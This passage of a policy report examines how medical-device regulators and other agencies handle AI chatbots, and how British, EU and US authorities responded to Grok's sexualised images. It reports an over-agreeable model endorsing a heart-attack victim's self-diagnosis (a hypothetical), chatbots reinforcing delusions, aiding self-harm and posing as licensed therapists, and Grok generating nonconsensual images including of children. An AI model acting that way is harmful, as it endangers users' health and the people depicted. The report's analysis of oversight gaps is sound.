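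The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the European test in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012). BioSemi sold a system that records electrical activity in the brain, and its competitor Brain Products argued that the system needed certification as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The court held that equipment for studying how the body works is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose.

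In the United States, FDA regulations let the agency look beyond a product's label and infer a company's intent from the product's design and distribution. Under a 2021 amendment, an authorised device does not acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that health professionals use it that way. The amendment does not settle whether a chatbot that was never authorised as a device could acquire a medical intended use merely because its provider knows that millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

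### The same answer from three products

Suppose a man having a heart attack tells the over-agreeable model that he thinks his chest pain is indigestion, and the model again agrees and suggests an antacid.

He may be using a general chatbot whose provider advertises it for writing, coding and everyday questions, and warns users in the terms of use not to rely on it for medical advice. Such a chatbot is probably not a medical device in any of the three jurisdictions. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview.

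Or he may be using a "wellness" companion built on the same model but sold for relaxation and better sleep. Its maker can reasonably argue that the app is not a device, but what the app told him about his chest could undermine that argument.

A diagnostic tool is a device in all three jurisdictions if its maker promises that it will find the cause of chest pain. In the United States, the maker would normally need FDA authorisation before selling it, and would then have to report serious malfunctions and injuries. EU law puts such software in a higher risk class if a wrong answer could cause serious harm or death, and an independent body has to assess it before sale.

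The man gets the same bad advice from all three products, but only the maker of the diagnostic tool was clearly required to check for this failure before launch.

### Where does wellness end?

Congress removed some software from the American definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One exclusion covers software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products in January 2026.

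According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, a low-risk app that promotes sleep or relaxation without mentioning illness is not a medical device. A low-risk app that links healthy habits to a chronic illness may be one, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it.

Whether the wellness policy applies can depend on how a company describes its app. The policy can cover an app if the company says that it tracks sleep and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety. If the company says that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer applies, even if the app's conversations with users are the same.

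Whatever the seller claims, a product loses its wellness status under the guidance if its interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases, treatment guidance, or prompts that recommend specific clinical action. The companion that suggested indigestion and an antacid may therefore be a device. But the FDA would first have to learn about the conversation, and it has said it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices.

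The same conditions could discourage a better answer. A wellness product may tell a user that seeing a health professional could help, as long as it does not name a disease or call a result abnormal. Read literally, those conditions would be broken by telling the man that he might be having a heart attack and should call an ambulance. The FDA wrote them mainly for products that measure things like heart rate, and it is unlikely to pursue a company for sending someone to hospital. A cautious lawyer might still advise the company to keep the message vague.

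Companies already offer AI features outside device review. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter products in 2024 that gives people wellness recommendations based on their data. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no FDA submission. The FDA warns that including a product under its wellness policy does not show that the product is safe or effective.

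### Software that advises doctors

The 2016 Act also excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions, and the FDA explains this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria:

- It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines.
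- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A chest pain tool for patients fails the third criterion. Under the guidance, as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The tool would still be a device if it were sold to emergency doctors, because they would have too little time to check its reasoning. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when they have to act quickly.

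Whether the FDA enforces device requirements can depend on how far ahead the software predicts. The agency does not intend to enforce them against software that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to help a doctor estimate the risk of future cardiovascular events. Software that uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight.

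The FDA relaxed one part of this policy in January. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with little basis in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will no longer regulate such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Political pressure may have affected how strictly the agency reads the exclusion, but the four criteria remain because Congress wrote them into the statute.

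The fourth criterion could be particularly hard for a language model for doctors to meet. The FDA recommends giving users a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm and what data it relied on. A company that rents its model from a large AI provider may not know enough about the model to write that account.

### Risk as harm from a fixed product

Device rules suit products such as pacemakers and X-ray machines. A manufacturer defines what the product does and for whom, lists the ways it could hurt a patient, and estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be. It then tests a particular version. A significant change means more testing and sometimes a new application to the regulator.

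The FDA has started to adapt this approach to generative AI. It published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The paper does not change policy, and the agency left open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

The FDA's discussion paper sorts software functions by how independently they act and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, though both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk of pointed advice, and sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as harm. Lenz's *Regulating a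 Moving Target* (2026) compares the scheme to the existing international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

Generative AI is hard to fit into this approach because its outputs are open-ended. An older AI tool that looks for tumours in scans gives a small range of answers, and researchers can count how many tumours it misses. A chatbot accepts almost any question and may give different answers to the same one. A conversation about stress can turn to chest pain after twenty messages, and no test can cover every possible conversation.

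The FDA's proposed solution resembles the way countries license doctors, who also cannot be examined on every possible patient. A manufacturer would run standard tests of the device's medical knowledge and safety, such as whether it recognises an emergency or sticks to its permitted subject. It would then check the device in more realistic conditions, which might involve old patient records, trained actors or a full clinical trial, depending on the risk.

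Lenz objects that the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write product requirements for software whose outputs vary. A manufacturer normally writes those requirements first and derives its pass mark from them. Without them, a company could run thousands of tests on the chest pain tool and still not know how many wrong answers would be too many.

### Can a company plan its updates in advance?

Manufacturers can already make planned changes to an AI device without a new application if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them.

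The maker of the chest pain tool might plan to add new treatment guidelines every six months. The plan could require the company to test each update on 2,000 stored cases and cancel it if the tool missed more emergencies than before. Such a plan works well for changes the company can predict and control.

If the provider of the underlying model releases an update that makes the model more agreeable, the toolmaker's plan probably does not cover the change, because the toolmaker did not choose it and may not know about it. The toolmaker could pay for continued access to the old version, but the provider may eventually withdraw it. Innolitics' analysis proposes repeating a standard set of tests every night, which could reveal an unexpected change quickly but would not prevent it.

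The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed this problem in November 2024. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) acknowledges that devices often rely on models that change quickly and "may not themselves be medical devices". The committee considered change control plans a useful framework for monitoring. It also wanted manufacturers to report error and hallucination rates, describe the underlying model's training data as far as possible, and plan closer monitoring when they knew little about the model. It accepted that a company using someone else's model might have trouble providing this information.

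In its 2026 paper, the FDA suggested that AI providers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device makers could then cite in their applications. MedTech Dive quoted a lawyer who compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. But the FDA noted that AI providers have "limited incentive to disclose". A provider that makes no medical claim can refuse, and the device maker will still have to prove that its product is safe.

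The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this because a pre-launch study covers only one version of the product. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, had opposed waiting until after approval to address the problem of models that change. He also warned that companies could use an FDA authorisation to defend themselves against injured patients' compensation claims. Lenz observed that the FDA has mentioned this kind of trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it.

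### The chatbots outside the meeting

In November 2025 the advisory committee met again to discuss mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying the meeting would cover devices intended for mental health conditions rather than widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, so the committee was mostly discussing products that could not yet be legally sold.

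The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's main example, a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could help people in rural areas and others with little access to care. They wanted a clinician to assess each patient first, an emergency plan in case symptoms got worse, and perhaps a single button for reaching human help. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They also called for independent trials before a company sold such a product without a prescription, and for versions designed for each age group of children.

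Speakers from outside the FDA repeatedly brought up chatbots that people were already using. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, warned that models can agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong said that general-purpose chatbots had reinforced delusions and assisted self-harm, and that many falsely claimed to be licensed therapists. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research centre, argued that the distinction between wellness and treatment is flawed because a vulnerable person can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis.

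Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, an app for stress and relationship problems, said that existing FDA policy already deals with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools. Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them. Hull has a commercial interest in keeping Ash from being regulated as a medical device, but he made a fair point that many people turn to AI because they cannot get other help.

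Specialised tools may do better than general ones. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that his team's early models, trained on online support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The team then had experts write training material based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and the resulting chatbot, Therabot, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. This supports careful development of a medical product, but it is not evidence about general chatbots that distressed people use.

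The FDA has taken limited action since that meeting. It has included some generative AI products in its TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect real-world data without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The agency has also listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among its work for the current fiscal year. In September the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI.

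Innolitics disagrees with that count because in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol, while the FDA uses the term only for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. If so, the agency has allowed a language model to talk to patients but not yet to make open-ended medical decisions.

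### Trials in Britain and guidance in Singapore

The MHRA launched its AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where existing device rules do not suit AI. Companies test products with the regulator and health service experts under controlled conditions. The five technologies chosen for the pilot included a Philips tool that drafts summaries for radiology reports and a system for monitoring AI in hospitals. These trials can help officials decide what evidence companies should provide about invented findings or declining performance. But the participants were developing products for healthcare, so the Airlock is much less useful for dealing with a general chatbot whose provider denies any medical purpose.

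Singapore updated its guidelines on AI in healthcare in 2026. Singapore General Hospital's *AI in healthcare a game changer for Singapore* explains that earlier approaches suited tools with a specific output, such as a patient's chance of kidney failure, whereas a single generative model can summarise records and suggest diagnoses. The updated guidelines have sections on generative AI and apps sold directly to consumers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MOH and HSA launch refreshed AI in healthcare guidelines* (2026). The guidelines also give examples of when AI software counts as a medical device.

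Singapore's guidelines are unusual in treating the underlying model as something to evaluate. The FDA's discussion paper instead proposes evaluating the finished device and leaves the manufacturer to deal with the model inside it. Evaluating the model could reveal a fault that many health products share, but Singapore's guidelines set out good practice and are not binding. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any jurisdiction they mapped outside the EU.

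### Should the seller's claims decide?

The best argument for the intended purpose test is that almost anything can have a medical use. People look up symptoms in search engines and encyclopaedias, and doctors calculate doses in spreadsheets. If medical use alone made a product a device, the provider of a general chatbot might need clinical evidence for every update, including one meant to improve the code it writes. The provider might respond by making the chatbot refuse all health questions, which would hurt people who get useful information from it.

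The test also puts duties on the company best able to meet them. The maker of a chest pain tool knows who should use it and can test it on suitable cases, whereas the provider of a general model cannot run a clinical trial for every illness its users might mention. The toolmaker also profits from claiming that the tool works, so it is fair to ask the maker for proof.

The objection is that patients do not choose products by their legal purpose, and a disclaimer cannot make a chatbot's answer about chest pain any safer. Agnew told the committee about a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. That figure shows that medical use is common, though it does not measure how many users were harmed or helped.

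The test can also reward companies for claiming less. A developer that wants to say its chatbot is designed for depression has to pay for evidence and wait for review. A competitor with a general companion chatbot can reach the same lonely or depressed people without doing either, if it is careful about its claims and features. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI health tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because no company wants to be the first to go through an unclear process.

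Some patient advocates want the FDA to look at use instead. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, asked the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices. This would cover products that users treat as therapists, but officials would have to decide how much medical use makes a product a device and what a provider should do about uses it never advertised. The FDA could start under its current approach by paying more attention to the responses wellness apps give users, since its guidance already treats functionality as evidence. General chatbots would be harder to regulate this way. In the August paper, the agency acknowledged that some generative AI in healthcare may fall outside its oversight, but Covington noted that the agency did not say which functions make a product a device.

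## What happens when several agencies act on the same AI incident?

In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in ordinary photographs. Grok's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), opened the chatbot's image tools to all users that December, according to a Virginia lawsuit described by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Most of the pictures were of women, and some were of children. Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe* put the total at 3 million images of girls and women in 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reported at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

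The Grok incident is a fairly good test of how mandates work, because agencies with very different statutes examined the same product within weeks of each other. Differences between their cases are therefore unlikely to come from the technology. They could still come from politics, budgets, or which version of Grok each agency examined, since some dealt only with the Grok account on X and others also with xAI's separate app and website.

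### Who acted, and when?

- **5 January 2026:** Ofcom contacted X and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting British users, according to Ofcom (2026). The ICO contacted both X and xAI on 7 January, as RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026) reports.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people.
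- **16 January:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told xAI to stop creating and distributing the images and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)).
- **26 January:** The European Commission opened an investigation.
- **3 February:** The ICO (2026) announced formal investigations into both X and xAI.
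- **16 February:** Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) notified X of an inquiry, which it announced the next day.
- **23 November:** Oregon and Virginia sued X, xAI's successor and their parent company, SpaceX.

None of these cases appears to have reached a final decision by early December. That is slow for the victims but fairly normal for this kind of law. The European Commission, for example, opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached a preliminary finding on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

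| Authority | Law | Question | Addressee | Possible remedy | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Did X do enough to stop illegal images spreading? | X | Orders to comply; fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Open, but narrower since October |
| ICO | UK data protection law | Did the firms use people's data lawfully and build in safeguards? | X and xAI | Fine or enforcement order | No known decision |
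| Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Did X have a legal basis, and did it assess the risks to people's data? | X | Fine or order | No known decision |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of its service? | X | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Undecided |
| California Attorney General | State laws on sexual images and unfair business practices | Did xAI create unlawful images or help others to? | xAI | Immediate halt | Letter sent in January; no known court ruling |
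| Oregon and Virginia attorneys general | State consumer protection laws | Did the companies mislead people about safeguards? | X, xAI's successor and SpaceX | Penalties, court orders and surrender of profits | Lawsuits just filed |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Not reported | Should people have access to Grok? | Not reported | Temporary ban | Bans announced in January |

Rankin does not name the agencies or statutes behind the two Asian bans, so the bans are weak evidence about mandates. They do show that a government can act against a whole service without first deciding whether the model, the app or the social network is at fault. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to block a site, but only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance.

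### One set of images, several legal questions

Officials largely agreed on what had gone wrong. The mandates of the ICO and its Irish counterpart cover personal data, but the ICO referred to "harmful sexualised image and video content", and the Irish regulator used similar words. The agencies differed when each had to turn its concern into a legal question.

Ofcom treated the images as content spreading on a platform. It asked whether X had assessed the risk, kept illegal images away from British users and taken them down quickly. It also asked whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, which comes close to examining the decision to launch the image tool. But that duty applies to X as a social network and does not cover how xAI trained the model.

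The two data protection authorities treated the images as a misuse of personal data. That approach works when a stranger has altered a woman's holiday photograph, but it works much less well for an image of an invented child, which may not depict any identifiable person. Such an image can still be illegal in Britain, and Bonta cited reports that xAI had produced photorealistic sexual images of children.

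Britain's data protection law is closely related to the GDPR, but the ICO is investigating both X and xAI, while the Irish inquiry names only X. The Irish inquiry may be narrower because the Irish authority is X's lead regulator in the EU. Whatever the reason, the wording of a statute does not fully determine which companies an agency investigates.

The Commission's case concerns systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One described child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports discussed minors mainly as viewers, to be protected by checking ages and controlling access to the platform, but the Grok case involved images of children.

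Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. If it disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing an AI product by describing it as a separate service.

Oregon and Virginia treated Grok as a product sold with false assurances. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. The Virginia Attorney General's *Recent Press Releases* describe the suit as seeking justice for Virginians with X accounts whom the company had misled about the safety of their data and images. A woman who has never used X could be a victim of the images but would not be one of those account holders. Oregon also calls the companies' conduct "unconscionable", which gives it an argument beyond deception (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 2026). Baltimore had sued in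 March under its own consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026).

California's law probably fits the harm best, because Bonta could object to the creation of the images themselves and address xAI directly. He relied partly on a deepfake pornography law that had taken effect two weeks earlier, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026).

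### Which chatbots did the Online Safety Act miss?

In its February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornography.

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it leaves out much of what the chatbot produces. Suppose a man asks the separate Grok app for a nude version of a colleague's photograph. If he posts the result on X, it becomes user-generated content that X has duties to deal with. Those duties do not apply if he keeps it on his phone, though the Act's separate rules on pornography may still require the app to check that he is an adult.

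Ofcom therefore said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". It kept demanding answers from xAI and considered a narrower investigation into age checks. Even perfect age checks would not stop an adult from using the app to make a nude image of a colleague. Ofcom had faced the same limit before. By January it had fined a site built to make nude images of people with AI, but the fine was for lacking robust age checks.

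The investigation into X also covered age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In October, Ofcom set aside its assessment of X's child safety duties, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

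Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain when the Grok scandal began. Creating one, or asking for one, became a crime on 6 February under the Data (Use and Access) Act, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). Parliament had passed the Act in 2025, so the offence was not a response to Grok. It applies most naturally to the person who types the request. *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the MP Jess Asato is testing in the High Court whether the developer is liable too.

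The government also confirmed plans to ban "nudification" tools. In *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, Burton noted doubts about whether a ban would cover a multi-purpose system such as Grok. Medical device law has a similar gap for general chatbots.

Parliament later changed how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots, though a new duty would not normally apply to images made before it took effect. Ministers had known about the problem before the scandal peaked. On 3 December 2025, the technology secretary told MPs that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots.

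With platforms, Ofcom continued to focus on how content spreads. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

### Did anyone examine the model?

An image model can undress someone in a photograph because it has learned from its training data what bodies look like and how to edit a picture realistically. A developer can make this harder by removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or using separate filters to check requests and finished pictures. The developer also writes the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request.

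Virginia alleges that xAI left out safeguards that most large developers use. According to Rankin, the state's complaint quotes published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and stating that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. xAI also advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 and accusations that the training data included child sexual abuse material.

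The company disputes this account. It blames people who deliberately broke its rules and worked around its safeguards, and says it promptly tightened its protections. No court has yet decided who is right.

Several authorities have asked about these choices. The ICO's investigation addresses them most directly, because it names xAI and covers both the development and the deployment of Grok. One of its questions, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*, is whether the companies built appropriate safeguards into Grok's design. The ICO has influenced other developers too. Ten leading AI firms promised data protection improvements after it called for evidence, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). The Irish inquiry covers the GDPR's duty to design products with data protection in mind, but it addresses X, not xAI.

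A group of American attorneys general asked xAI how it would ensure that Grok was "no longer capable" of making nonconsensual, sexually explicit images (D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Labour MP Jess Asato's legal claim also concerns harms from xAI's design choices (Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*, 2026).

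At least some agencies therefore paid attention to the model, but none appears to have published an account of how its training and safeguards produced the images. Oregon and Virginia relied heavily on journalists' investigations, which suggests that they had limited technical evidence of their own when they sued. They may get more through the courts. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom ran a behavioural audit of X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices. An audit like this can show what the service does for an ordinary user but is much less useful for finding out why.

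The company's early fixes also suggest that the cause deserved more attention, because restricting one way of using the model left others open. The company first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images, which Virginia said "simply made that generation profitable". Virginia also alleges that people could still make the images on the separate app and website after X announced its January restrictions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Grok still producing sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented.

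### Was the overlap useful?

If Ofcom had been the only agency involved, xAI would have faced questions about little besides age checks. The ICO could investigate how xAI had used personal data, and California could object to the images themselves. Overlap also gives some protection if one case fails. Italy's fine against OpenAI failed over jurisdiction, but if one agency lost here for a similar reason, the others could continue.

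The combined pressure may have led X to act quickly. It announced restrictions within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, long before any agency could have imposed a fine. But the Asian bans, the American investigations and a public outcry came at almost the same time, so it is impossible to say which agency was responsible.

Having several agencies act on the same incident duplicates work. X has to answer four British and European authorities about much the same events, and the British and Irish data protection cases cover very similar questions. Each authority needs its own evidence and enough technical skill to understand it. Ofcom and the ICO say they are working closely together, which should help. But each agency may still leave the model, the hardest part, to the others, as Gersen warned.

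On the evidence so far, the overlap did more good than harm, though it is too early to say whether it left the shared cause unexamined. That criticism will be much weaker if the ICO publishes detailed findings on xAI's training and safeguards, but will look much stronger if the cases end only with rulings on slow removal, missing paperwork and misleading advertising.

Vergnolle suspects that Europe's problem is weak enforcement more than a lack of law. The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect in early December, while the Commission's case under the older Digital Services Act was still undecided. The US government was also pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement of that Act. If the Commission closes the case without a meaningful penalty, politics may explain the result better than any limit in its mandate.

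### Why quieter risks are different

The Grok images were unusually easy for agencies to act on. They were public, victims could recognise themselves, and sharing them was already a crime in Britain. A journalist could test for the fault by typing a sentence. Vergnolle similarly argues that if regulators cannot enforce the Digital Services Act against child sexual abuse material, they are unlikely to do better with disinformation or addictive design.

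The number of agencies that responded to Grok is a poor guide to how many would respond to problems the public may never see, such as a model that gradually becomes too agreeable or a model that helps one criminal find a flaw in a hospital's software. There is also a selection effect. Researchers can compare agencies' responses to Grok because the incident fitted so many mandates, but an incident that fitted none might never produce an official case to study.

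## How common is the pattern across countries?

Incidents like Grok can show how mandates work but not how widely governments depend on them. Two broader studies, from August and September 2026, counted laws, guidance and other official documents. Schwab and colleagues covered twenty jurisdictions where no locally based company has trained a frontier model. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 U.S. federal documents with the opinions of 272 experts.

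### How to count the rules of twenty jurisdictions

The twenty jurisdictions include Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, as well as the EU, which is counted separately from its members France and Germany. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that contained provisions aimed at risks specific to such models. They found 101. A law like the GDPR, which does not mention such models, would presumably not qualify, so the study leaves out much of the older law that agencies apply to AI.

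The researchers then extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Each record normally covered one section of a document. For each record, they noted who has the duty, how firm the wording is and whether the document is binding law. For reporting duties, they added the recipient, the trigger, the deadline and the penalty. If a full search of a jurisdiction found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence.

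The result was 382 provisions and 205 absences. An AI model, Claude Opus, proposed the coding for about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

### Old agencies and the firms they already supervise

The documents name 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Governments created 31 of them for that purpose. The other 113, nearly four in five, existed before they took on AI. Of these, 84 have since received a formal AI mandate, and 29 deal with AI without one.

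This directly measures how much AI governance is inherited, but it is less striking than it sounds because almost any new subject goes to existing parts of government at first. The 144 bodies also include 53 ministries and departments, whose remits are usually much broader than a device regulator's. The 33 sector regulators and 15 data protection authorities are better examples of agencies whose statutes might narrow their view of AI.

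Of the 101 documents, 25 govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Financial services has the most provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17, criminal law with 12 and elections with 11. Only 25 of the 97 provisions apply to providers. Four of those concern evaluating the model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Three are in Singapore's health guidance and one is in a 2024 review by Britain's competition authority. The enforceable sector rules apply to AI systems already running inside organisations that officials supervise.

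The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Schwab and colleagues describe this as ordinary supplier risk management applied to AI. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

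Old mandates may not be the only reason for this. These jurisdictions have no frontier developer at home, so their legislators might have concentrated on banks, hospitals and online platforms regardless of which agencies they had. The EU and South Korea are in the same position, but both passed general AI laws, and they are the only two of the twenty with binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess risk. A new statute can evidently put duties on developers even when most of them are abroad.

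The study also found that, outside the few places that regulate models before release or have an authority that monitors them, duties to assess risk mostly concern fundamental rights and general harm to society. Schwab and colleagues trace this language to data protection law. That gives some support to the idea that older law affects what officials count as an AI risk, though a legislature might also choose those words because they describe what its voters care about.

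The study is a working draft, and its abstract and main text are inconsistent. The abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the main text counts an article of South Korea's 2025 AI law as such a requirement. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. They excluded the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. They also excluded defence and national security, where much of the law is unpublished. They present the link between old institutions and rules for deployers as a hypothesis for others to test.

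### Why can a serious AI incident go unreported?

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. The other ten have 27 provisions between them, some of which are only plans or recommendations. Eight of the 27 use a borrowed channel, a reporting route built for another kind of incident. Seven of those eight are in guidance, and the eighth is in India's 2026 rules for online platforms.

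The borrowed routes come from four older regimes, for financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, and online safety. Reusing them makes sense because the regulator already has powers over the firms, and the firms know where to send a report. Some older regimes are also better developed than anything written for AI. Financial resilience rules, for example, require firms to group related incidents to look for a common cause, but Schwab and colleagues found no such requirement in the AI documents.

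A reporting route borrowed from another field usually keeps its old trigger, so it can miss harm caused by AI. Suppose a government benefits chatbot wrongly tells disabled people that they do not qualify for support, and thousands of them never apply. This could go on for months without triggering a report under any of four existing kinds of rule. A cyber reporting rule may require an attack or an outage, and the chatbot has had neither. A data breach rule does not apply because no personal information has leaked. Banks have no suspicious transaction to report because the payments were never made. An online safety rule may cover illegal posts, but a wrong answer about benefits is not one.

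Agarwal and Nene found the same problem in Indian phone networks. The wider study cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because it records only what the documents require. An organisation might report a serious failure voluntarily, or might have to report it under general laws that the study did not include.

### Two old triggers that officials adapted

Regulators can adapt an existing trigger to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to file a report when they become suspicious because of generative AI or a deepfake, whether in their own dealings or a customer's conduct. The report goes through the usual channel, but the authority can pick out the cases that involve AI. According to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, the authority's document includes case studies and a list of warning signs, which firms should build into their monitoring systems.

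India has made a smaller change. CERT-In, its computer emergency team, now lists attacks that use AI among the events firms must report within six hours. In May, it also published a blueprint on such attacks (CERT-In, 2026).

Both agencies updated which methods trigger a report but still focus on the harm they were created to deal with. A deepfake that fools a bank now clearly belongs in an Israeli money-laundering report, and an AI-assisted break-in belongs in an Indian cyber report, but neither change would help with the benefits chatbot.

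Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, went further by creating a new reporting trigger. Courts must report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the council can order corrections. Apart from two EU provisions, this is the only reporting duty in the study with both a deadline and a consequence. An existing institution can therefore write a fairly complete rule for AI without waiting for a new regulator, although this rule applies only to the courts.

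### What do American federal documents cover?

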